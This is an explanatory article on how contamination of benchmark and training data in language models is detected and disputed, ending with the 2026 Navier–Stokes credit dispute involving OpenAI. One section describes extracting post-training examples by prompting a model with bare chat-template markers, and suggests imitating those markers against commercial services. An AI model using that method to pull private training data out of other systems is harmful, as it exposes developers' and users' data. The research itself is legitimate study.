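Reinforcement learning can remove the signs that a model was previously fine-tuned on test questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, using answers from a stronger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on other problems. The table compares the average benchmark scores with those of a model that never trained on the test questions.

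| Fine-tuning data | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Clean plus test questions | 47.2% | 45.6% |

The contaminated model kept an advantage of about five points. (Wang and colleagues report 7.1 points because they compare the contaminated model with the clean model before reinforcement learning.) Meanwhile, the AUC of a test based on average log-probability fell from 0.75 to 0.61. In a longer run of 156 steps, this test and similar ones performed close to chance. The AUC of a test that also used a reference model fell less in the shorter run, from 0.89 to 0.80.

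Clipping again caused the drop in AUC. When the researchers removed it from the same reinforcement-learning method, the AUC fell only to 0.73. They argue that clipping dampens the influence of unusual correct answers, which are more common for questions the model has not trained on. The model then settles on its typical answers to those questions and becomes more confident in them, until those questions look like the ones it has trained on. The model does not appear to have forgotten the test questions, because its scores did not fall to the clean model's level. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination either.

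Contamination in the last step of training can be just as hard to detect. Wang and colleagues took models that were already good at reasoning and finished by fine-tuning them on test questions with full reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most of the detectors they tried did little better than chance. The model had also become more confident on similar questions that were not in its training data, much as Spiesberger and colleagues' models improved on murder mysteries they had not been trained on.

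Developers routinely apply reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, so an honest developer who overlooked some test questions in the training data would hide them in the same way without meaning to. Training can also hide a trace from standard tests without erasing it. Most of the effect of the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted survived post-training.

### Getting a model to write out its training examples

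Researchers can also use the chat template to detect this data. Developers usually introduce the template's markers only in post-training, so a model may associate them with the examples used at that stage. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's message. The model then generated both a user's request and a response. The researchers repeated this a million times and searched the 939,000 published fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each result.

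A search for near-identical wording found almost no matches. A second search used embeddings to compare the texts by meaning, and counted a match when the similarity was at least 0.95. By a conservative estimate, the first search missed at least nine tenths of the training data that the model reproduced. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice problem and its worked explanation but changed most of the wrong options. The wording was only 70% similar, but the embedding similarity was 0.99.

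Examples were easier to extract if the data contained many versions of them or if similar texts had appeared earlier in training. To test how useful the extracted material was, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of the generated examples. It did about as well as the official version on most benchmarks, but scored 50% instead of 66% on following instructions.

These results show that a model's outputs can reveal the general content of its post-training data, but they are less conclusive about individual items. An ordinary school problem written by a model will often be close to one in a collection of 939,000, and two problems with different numbers can have very similar embeddings. A close match to a research problem with an unusual statement would be stronger evidence that the problem was in the training data.

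Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning on questions and final answers. The 100,000 texts it generated included some training questions word for word. One asks for the quotient of two polynomials, and the model followed it with its own working and the correct answer. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of generating some training questions from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵. The researchers do not know how this happens, and it surprised them because the reward is based on the answer and should not teach the model to write the question.

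Dai and colleagues found no trace in the probabilities of the solutions, but Barbero and colleagues looked at the questions, so the two results are compatible. An investigator who suspects that a problem was in the reinforcement-learning data may do better to test its statement than its proof. However, part of the rise could come from the model's general shift towards maths problems, so the test would need to compare the question with similar ones that were not in the data.

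This approach mostly fails for commercial models, because the service adds the template itself and users cannot send the opening markers alone. Barbero and colleagues think imitating the markers might get around this restriction, but they tested only open models.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

Several of these studies need both the base model and its post-trained version. Comparing the two can show at which stage a text entered the training data, as it did for Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 questions. If only the post-trained version could continue a distinctive problem statement, the post-training data would be the obvious place to look for it.

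Comparing a model's answers before and after later training can also show how much that training changed them. Wu and colleagues measured the overlap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers before and after reinforcement learning with random rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.60 for MATH-500 and 0.25 for the five-step arithmetic problems. They take the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that the model already had those answers.

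Post-training changes a model's behaviour on everything, so a before-and-after comparison needs a control group. Dai and colleagues subtract the change on unpractised problems from the change on practised ones, a method known as difference-in-differences. In their experiment with MATH-500, the effect of practice on accuracy was

(17.0 − 14.1) − (8.8 − 13.2) = 7.3 percentage points

Without the control group, the estimate would have been only 2.9 points.

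A single disputed result has no such average. If the base model never finds a proof but the post-trained version does, reinforcement learning may have taught the model that proof or made it better at proofs in general. Investigators could ask both versions to prove similar problems that are unsolved or newly solved. If the post-trained version improved only on the disputed problem, that would be suspicious, but it would not identify the training item.

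Outsiders can rarely make even this comparison. According to Zhang and colleagues, many recent open releases include the model after reinforcement learning but not the base model or the data. Leading companies generally sell access only to the finished model. They also have a commercial reason to keep earlier versions private. Barbero and colleagues describe post-training data as a significant competitive asset, and comparing a base model with its finished version would help rivals work out what that data had added.

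## Do scores fall on problems published after the cutoff?

Outsiders who can only query a company's finished model can still compare its scores on old and new problems. In March 2023 Horace He, a software engineer, posted that GPT-4 had solved all ten of the easy pre-2021 problems he tried from the programming contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent easy ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) cited his post in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* and looked for the same drop across thousands of problems.

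Comparing scores on problems published before and after the cutoff is a natural experiment, because the publication date determines whether the model could have trained on a problem. If the two sets are otherwise alike, a sudden fall in the score at the cutoff suggests that the model solved some of the earlier problems from memory. A slow decline over several years would more likely mean that the problems were getting harder.

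### Allowing for harder problems

A second model with a later cutoff can help show whether scores fall because the first model memorized the old problems or because the new ones are harder. In a hypothetical example, model A's training data ends in December and model B's ends the following June. Both are tested on old problems, published before December, and new ones, published from January to June.

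| Model | Old problems | New problems | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cutoff December) | 70% | 48% | 22 points |
| B (cutoff June) | 74% | 66% | 8 points |

Model B could have trained on both sets, so its fall estimates how much harder the new problems are. The difference-in-differences is

(A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new) = 22 − 8 = 14 percentage points

which estimates how much A gained from having trained on the old problems.

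The estimate assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores equally. If B were good enough to score 99% and 98%, its one-point fall would understate the change in difficulty, and the estimate of memory's effect would rise to 21 points. B's training data probably contained more copies of the old problems than of the new ones. If so, part of its 8-point fall is also due to memory, and 14 is too low. With 100 problems in each set, the standard error is about 9 points if the four scores are independent, so the 14 points could be due to chance. With 30 problems in each set, the standard error is about 17 points.

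A suitable second model can be hard to find. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to compare models that could have trained on a benchmark with models too old to have done so. Among 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough. A larger set of 69 models included a few old enough, but they were much weaker than the rest, and the estimated effect of contamination on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged it. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, when the models on either side were similar in ability.

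### Codeforces and Project Euler

Roberts and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of memory than a lower score. They checked whether a model does better on problems that many people have copied to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, because those problems are more likely to be in its training data. If the copies help only with problems from before the model's cutoff, memory is a good explanation.

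They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose stated cutoff was September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before that date and 1,378 from after it. Each model wrote one program per problem, and the researchers recorded the share of test cases it passed. They also tested the models on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, but asked for the answer directly. They then estimated how success depended on the logarithm of the number of times a problem was mentioned on GitHub, controlling for the problem's difficulty rating on its site. The table gives the odds ratio for each additional unit of that logarithm, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means GitHub mentions made no difference.

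| Problems and model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5 | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 1.478 (1.206–1.749) | None solved |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5 | 1.277 (0.986–1.567) | None solved |

GPT-4 is more likely to solve a Codeforces problem that has more copies on GitHub, but only if the problem was published before the cutoff. Harder problems could explain lower scores after the cutoff, but they would not easily explain why this link disappears. The effect is small, since an odds ratio of 1.045 raises a pass rate of 30% to about 31%.

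The other results are weaker. GPT-3.5's change on Codeforces, from 1.025 to 1.014, is within the margin of error. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model may have had more training on problems from after the cutoff. On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the 70 or so later problems, so it was impossible to test whether GitHub mentions predicted success on them. The models were also no better at recalling the titles of problems that appeared more often on GitHub, which is a little surprising if they had memorised those problems. The Codeforces problems also changed over time. The median input in the published example tests was 18 characters long before the cutoff and 38 after it.

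### A new version of an old test

Researchers can write new problems instead of waiting for them to appear. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitates GSM8K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, and the researchers kept the set private so that developers could not train on it.

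The researchers who built GSM1k tried to match the difficulty of GSM8K. The problem writers aimed for the same mix of solution lengths, and the researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

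The models whose scores fell most did about 8% worse on GSM1k. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on it, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores fell could solve new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models with larger falls tended to assign higher probabilities to the GSM8K test text, with a rank correlation of 0.36. That fits memorisation, but there were exceptions. The developers of Llemma, an open mathematics model, had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, yet its score hardly fell. A version of Mistral trained by reinforcement learning had one of the largest falls but assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that this model learned about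 correct solutions through the reward, even if it never trained on the test questions.

### Tests built from new contests

Mathematics contests supply new problems every year, and the organisers check them for originality. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on these problems a few hours to a few days after each contest. LiveCodeBench uses the same approach for programming contests.

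Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination in older contests by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. If the top 5% of students scored at least 60% in 2025 and 65% in 2024, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should have scored about 65% on the 2024 problems. A 2024 score of 80% would be 15 points higher than expected.

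Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than the human results predicted. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a harder and less famous tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. This is fairly strong evidence that many models had an unfair advantage on AIME 2024. But human results are an imperfect baseline, because different problems are hard for people and for models. Nearly all the models were worse at geometry and combinatorics than at algebra, so a contest with more geometry could lower their scores without lowering the students'.

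Problems in a new contest may also have appeared online before. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems, and found similar ones for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. The first AIME problem is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base b, those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A search for matching words would probably have missed this. The matches were mostly for easy problems, and the researchers do not think they affected the overall results.

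The date of a forum post is even less reliable as a sign that a problem is new, because a post from this year may discuss a problem from a contest decades ago. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) built both training data and a test from problems that people had discussed online.

By 2026, the best models scored so high on new contests that this method had almost stopped being useful. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the follow-up to MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. OpenAI released that model in April, two months after the contests, so the dates do not rule out that it was trained on the problems. Apex is a set of 12 problems from 2025 contests that no model could solve when the researchers chose them that August. The best score on it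 has since reached 80%. Later models are more capable, but their developers have also had more time to train them on the solutions.

MathArena now also takes questions from the abstracts of new research papers. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of those from January to April 2026. The researchers turn off web search for these questions so that a model can't find the paper. They also use a language model to reject questions whose answers follow from earlier work, but it may not recognise all of them.

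### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of how well models fix real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that people reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, so all the human fixes are older than the models of 2026, and the benchmark has no newer tasks for comparison.

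OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks. In February 2026, after the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, the company announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks were faulty, and models had trained on the solutions.

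OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task did not mention. One set of tests needed a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others. The audit covered only these harder tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them and solved every other task would score about 84%.

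GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A faulty task like this can work somewhat like a canary string, because if a model produces an arbitrary name, that name was probably in its training data. However, a name chosen by a programmer can sometimes be guessed, unlike a random string.

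OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Other models judged how much they revealed and checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some tasks, all three reproduced the solution or exact details of the task:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's ID and part of its description, and named the right file and function and the new condition in the code.
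- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for another task, and quoted the four lines of code that the fix had removed and the comment above them.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID, and gave details of the description and the exact change to the code.

The Gemini example is the most convincing. The hint to GPT-5.2 already contained half of the new condition. The lines that Claude quoted were in the software before the fix, so Claude could have learned them from an older copy. Gemini may have learned the corrected code from a later version of Django rather than from the benchmark, but the solution would still have been in its training data. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce, or how much this raised its score.

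The company instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a whole solution word for word. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, estimated from an audit of the full set that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because a model would have to guess or remember exact class names.

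OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers reviewing them separately judged 34.1% broken. On either count, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks. It may have remembered the solutions, but some tests were also lax enough to accept an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* noted that the company did not name another replacement. OpenAI asked for new tests written by experienced developers.

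### What else can raise or lower a score

A score can fall on new problems even if the model never trained on the old ones. Developers often compare several checkpoints on a well-known test and release the one that scores highest. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 8 points above its true level, and it will lose that advantage on a new test. Zhang and colleagues mention this kind of selection as a possible cause of the falls on GSM1k.

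Post-training on similar contests can instead keep scores high on new problems. A model trained on twenty years of AIME problems may do well on this year's, because the contest reuses the same kinds of problem. The high score reflects a real ability to solve new AIME problems, but that ability may not extend much further, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with murder mysteries.

Web search can distort the comparison in either direction. If solutions to both the old and new problems are online, a model with a browser can look them all up, and its score will not fall at the cutoff. If the new problems come from a contest that ended an hour ago, only the old solutions will be online, so the score will fall even if the model memorised nothing.

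### Why a steady score does not prove that the data was clean

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently strong model can do equally well on new problems even if it has trained on the old ones. Among the Mistral models they tested, only the largest, Mistral Large, showed no fall on GSM1k, and they thought it unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the data for that model alone. A model that scores 97% on a new contest can score at most three percentage points higher on an old one, even if it remembers the answers.

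Problems published after the stated cutoff may also be contaminated, either because the developer kept collecting data after that date or because earlier versions of the problems were already online. The scores on problems from before and after the cutoff are then both too high, and the difference between them shrinks.

Training on test questions does not always raise a model's score on them. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately fine-tuned a model on some questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, and held back others. For the study to succeed, accuracy on the trained questions had to rise by at least 5 points relative to the held-back ones. It fell by 22 points instead, and the researchers counted the study as a failure. A model like this would appear uncontaminated in any comparison of scores, even though it had trained on the test.

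Rewording old questions avoids the problem of dates, but it can still miss contamination. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models' scores on original and paraphrased questions and found that the two rankings were almost identical. They conclude that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts. However, the typical model gained nothing from the original wording compared with a clean reference model, so the results would also fit if few of the models had memorised much. The method also missed models that the data's creators had deliberately trained on the paraphrases, although newly written questions exposed them. *LeakScale* (2026) gave models private information about half of a benchmark at a time, and the effect on their scores persisted after changes to both the wording and the structure of the tasks.

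Averages can also hide contamination that affects only a few problems. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes the amount of contamination in training from the share of the tested items that the model trained on. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems it trained on and half of all others, and it trained on one in ten of the old problems. It would score 54% on the old problems and 50% on the new ones. With 500 problems in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a comparison of this size would probably not detect the effect. If the model had memorised the solution to one of the 500 old problems, its average would rise by only a tenth of a point.

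## Could users' unpublished work have reached the model?

An idea that exists only in private drafts won't turn up in a web crawl, but it can still reach a model if the company trains on what its users type. Several disputes over unpublished ideas arose in 2026, after researchers typed their work into a company's chatbot or coding tool and the company then announced a similar AI result. Average scores cannot settle these disputes, because each one concerns a single idea.

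### What the companies' rules allow

The rules depend mainly on the type of account. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) summarised OpenAI's rules as of September 2026, and *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported what happens to old chats when a user opts out. The entries for Anthropic and Google describe the terms those companies published in 2025.

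| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts and paid API | After opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out | No training by default | New chats stay out; earlier ones remain eligible |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, with the switch on until the user turns it off | No training by default | New chats stay out; training that has already begun continues |
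| Google | Trains on Gemini chats while the activity setting is on, the default for adults | No training by default | New chats stay out; Google keeps chats that reviewers have read for up to three years |

(An API is the interface through which other programs use a model.)

An opt-out therefore protects only later conversations. If a mathematician has discussed a problem with ChatGPT since January and opts out on 1 June, OpenAI can still use the previous five months of chats, even for models it has not yet begun to train. Sending feedback can also make a conversation available for training, as Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 shows.

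Researchers at the same university can have different protection against training on their chats. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free accounts for academics. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says OpenAI will not train on data from these workspaces by default. The company planned to admit 10,000 researchers that summer and 100,000 by the end of 2027. A mathematician who joined in August may have spent the previous year using a personal account, and the new account does not protect those older chats.

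### How a reviewed chat enters post-training

A chat can enter post-training through people who grade the model's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, describes hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI pays to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the replies. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI told the site that it tries to remove personal information first but that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

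Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that rating replies is a standard part of training; the news was the size of the programme and its use of real chats. Two ChatGPT users have since sued, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

Suppose a mathematician pastes a three-page sketch of a proof into a chat and asks for help with a gap. The model writes two replies. One restates the key lemma correctly and fills the gap, and the other wrongly calls the sketch hopeless. A reviewer prefers the first. Preference tuning then makes the first reply more probable relative to the second, given the sketch. This kind of training normally adjusts the model only on its replies and uses the mathematician's message as context, but the model still learns to write the lemma because the preferred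 reply restates it.

A developer could also train on the whole of the same chat as ordinary text, in which case the model would learn to predict the sketch too. It could turn the theorem into a reinforcement-learning problem and store the answer for the verifier, or keep only the question and have another model answer it. OpenAI does not say which of these it does with research conversations.

Removing names from users' chats does not keep their unpublished work out of the training data. A de-identified chat about a proof still contains the proof, and a specialist might recognise its author from the mathematics alone.

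Some part of a long project can be likely to enter the training data even if the company trains on very few chats. OpenAI says that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics and send about 8.4 million messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the company trains on one in every 1,000 of these messages, chosen at random, and that a research project runs to 2,000 messages. The chance that at least one of them is chosen is about 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). If the decisive idea appears in 200 of the messages, the chance that it is included is about 18%. If it appears in only one, the chance is 0.1%. A company may therefore have good reason to think that a user's decisive idea was never in the training set, even if it cannot rule out that the user's data helped its models.

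The documents that Cox describes concern how ChatGPT talks to users. Reviewers trained it to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. The documents show that private conversations are used in post-training, but nothing in Cox's account suggests that a reviewer read any of the disputed mathematics.

### The dates in the Navier–Stokes case

The fullest record comes from the Navier–Stokes dispute, because both sides published accounts with dates. The equations for a fluid of constant density are

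∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. Setting ν = 0 gives the Euler equations. A solution blows up if it starts out smooth and the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers its million-dollar prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, blowup never happens without an outside force, in infinite space (A) or in a periodic box (B). Under statements C and D, blowup can happen in infinite space (C) or in a periodic box (D), and a smooth outside force f is allowed. OpenAI proved C and D.

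Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a private capacity, had been trying to prove the same statements. They started from work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had produced blowup with a rough force. Buckmaster and Alpöge wanted to produce it with a smooth force. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

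| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Until August | The pair make slow progress for most of a year and prove preliminary results | Buckmaster |
| 15 August | They obtain blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training its new internal model | OpenAI |
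| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and launches its agents | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician that the pair will soon post some work, without describing it | Buckmaster |
| 1–5 September | Nearly 100 agents solve an Euler problem in about 50 hours; OpenAI gives the solution to the Navier–Stokes agents and later moves them to a further-trained model | OpenAI |
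| 5 September | The agents complete the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and tells Buckmaster of the proof | Both |
| 7 September | The pair publish | Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes | OpenAI |

The pair's Euler proof existed for 13 days before OpenAI began training the new model and 21 days before the agents finished. To train on the proof in that time, OpenAI would have had to move it from a user's session into a training run very quickly. That is not impossible, since the model was still in training while the agents worked, and the pair were rewriting the proof around the clock at the time. But the drafts from earlier months had far longer to enter the training data.

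We can infer little about the age of the data from the 28 August date. OpenAI writes that it had been training the model since that day, but doesn't say whether it started from scratch or from an existing model. If it used an existing model, the weights would already reflect what that model had learned. OpenAI has not published a date for the latest user data in either the first version or the further-trained one.

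Nobody has said publicly what kind of account the pair used. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* notes that it is unclear whether Buckmaster had Codex under an enterprise agreement or as an individual, which may determine whether OpenAI could train on the drafts. Buckmaster says he paid OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but he could have received such a bill with either type of account.

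### What OpenAI's two statements cover

OpenAI said on 8 September that it was unlikely but possible that the pair's de-identified data had influenced the system through training. By 11 September, a spokesperson had told the Australian broadcaster ABC that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's recent prompts to have influenced the system. A user of the mathematicians' forum Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted the reply and asked why it covered only two months.

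| | 8 September | By 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
| Products | All of OpenAI's | Codex |
| Data | De-identified data derived from use | Prompts |
| Period | No limit given | "The last two months" |
| Answer | Influence unlikely but possible | Influence impossible, "including training" |

The second statement goes back two months from 11 September, to 11 July, so it covers the advance of 15 August, the Lean check and the rewriting that followed. If the statement is true, the finished Euler proof did not reach OpenAI's model through Buckmaster's Codex sessions.

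It does not cover Buckmaster's drafts from before July, anything he typed into ChatGPT, or Alpöge's accounts. Leaving out Alpöge's accounts matters because the two worked together, and Buckmaster says Alpöge sent him the first machine-generated proof. That proof may have come from Claude, in which case OpenAI would not have had it from that source, but Buckmaster does not say which model wrote it.

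Both statements can be true. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI checked its records between 8 and 11 September and found that the model contained no user data from after early July. It could then be certain about August but still uncertain about the spring. But the spokesperson, as quoted, gave no reason for the two-month limit, and outsiders cannot check it.

OpenAI's other denials mostly concern access. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical research, told Wired that his team had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, denied that anyone had read what the two typed and said that the agents could not browse the live web. Both statements could be accurate even if the model had trained on old drafts, because training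 does not require a person to look anything up. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI about both access and training on 6 September and was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training.

OpenAI could search its records to find out whether the drafts were in the training data, provided it can still trace de-identified text to its source. To find out whether the drafts made a difference, it would have to retrain the model without them. One attempt at the proof with each version would prove little, because either could succeed or fail by chance. OpenAI said at its press conference that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. At that price, ten attempts with each version would cost $300 million, plus the cost of retraining.

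### How the Euler results differ

Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force, f in the equation above, which they chose to help cause the blowup. OpenAI's agents proved that the equations can blow up without that help, when f = 0.

When the equation includes a force, a mathematician can design a flow that blows up, calculate the force needed to balance the equation, and then try to show that this force stays smooth. Without a force, the flow has to satisfy the equation by itself, so someone who had the pair's proof could not get OpenAI's result by deleting the force from it.

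The companies and the press are less consistent about how similar the methods are. OpenAI wrote that the proofs "differ significantly". Bubeck told Scientific American that the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's, but the magazine adds that OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem did follow a method similar to theirs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. The Euler result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't rule out that the agents got the idea of a smooth force from somewhere else when they turned to Navier–Stokes.

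Buckmaster regarded the idea of using a smooth force as the warning sign. He knew of almost nobody else who was trying to solve the prize problem that way, and he did not think a model given only the problem statement would settle on that approach within days.

### Other sources for the same idea

The problem statement itself suggests using a force, since statements C and D explicitly allow one. OpenAI says it assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Any group working on C or D would have had reason to try a force, because a force makes blowup easier to produce.

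The published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is the most obvious source for the construction. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the pair's strategy, which departed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using. OpenAI's paper places its construction in a line of research that includes theirs, and Buckmaster himself credits them with the basic idea of the programme. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, so the model could have been trained on them, and the agents could also have read them in their stored copy of the internet.

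The stored copy could not have contained the pair's own papers, because those came out on 7 September, two days after the agents finished. It could have contained earlier talks, or forum posts by people who had heard about the work. OpenAI has not said when it made the copy.

An unpopular method is also less surprising when a company tries many methods at once. OpenAI encouraged its groups of agents to explore different approaches. Suppose each group had only a 2% chance of choosing the Madrid strategy. With 50 groups choosing independently, the chance that at least one would choose it is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If this was the strategy that worked, it is also the one the public heard about. Buckmaster's argument is therefore much weaker for 10,000 agents than for one model making one choice.

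Rumours about Anthropic's models may have mattered more than any document. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of solving the problem in the millions of dollars, and Altman confirmed that the rumours had prompted the attempt. A credible report that an AI system has just solved a famous problem is very useful to someone deciding whether to spend that much.

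It is unclear how much more OpenAI learned from the rumour. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had been passed to the company, and Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI then adopted the pair's method. OpenAI says it began with all the open Millennium problems and moved its agents to Navier–Stokes only because the Euler result looked promising.

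The timing means that the pair's work may have had some influence on OpenAI's choice of Navier–Stokes. The company's own explanation is sufficient, since a solution to the Euler problem is a good reason to try Navier–Stokes next. But if the Euler agents started on 1 September, their 50 hours ended on about 3 September, the day Buckmaster wrote to the OpenAI mathematician. His message did not name a problem, but he is known for his work on fluid equations, and Bubeck says that Alpöge had contacted an OpenAI employee the day before. Anyone who connected the rumour with Buckmaster could have guessed which prize problem it concerned. OpenAI says it realised later whom the rumour was about, and that by 6 September it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. It does not say which day it made the connection.

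None of this requires user data. The published papers could have supplied the strategy, the rumour could have supplied the motive, and the agents' own Euler proof gave them a start. Drafts from before July might have added some of the preliminary results or a hint that a smooth force was worth pursuing, but any such contribution was probably small compared with what was already public. Buckmaster says that he does not know whether OpenAI used the pair's data and that he is accusing nobody.

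### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technical University of Dresden, had asked OpenAI similar questions a month earlier. On 1 August the company announced that Astra had settled ten problems. For one of them, the model constructed the first known group that is not sofic.

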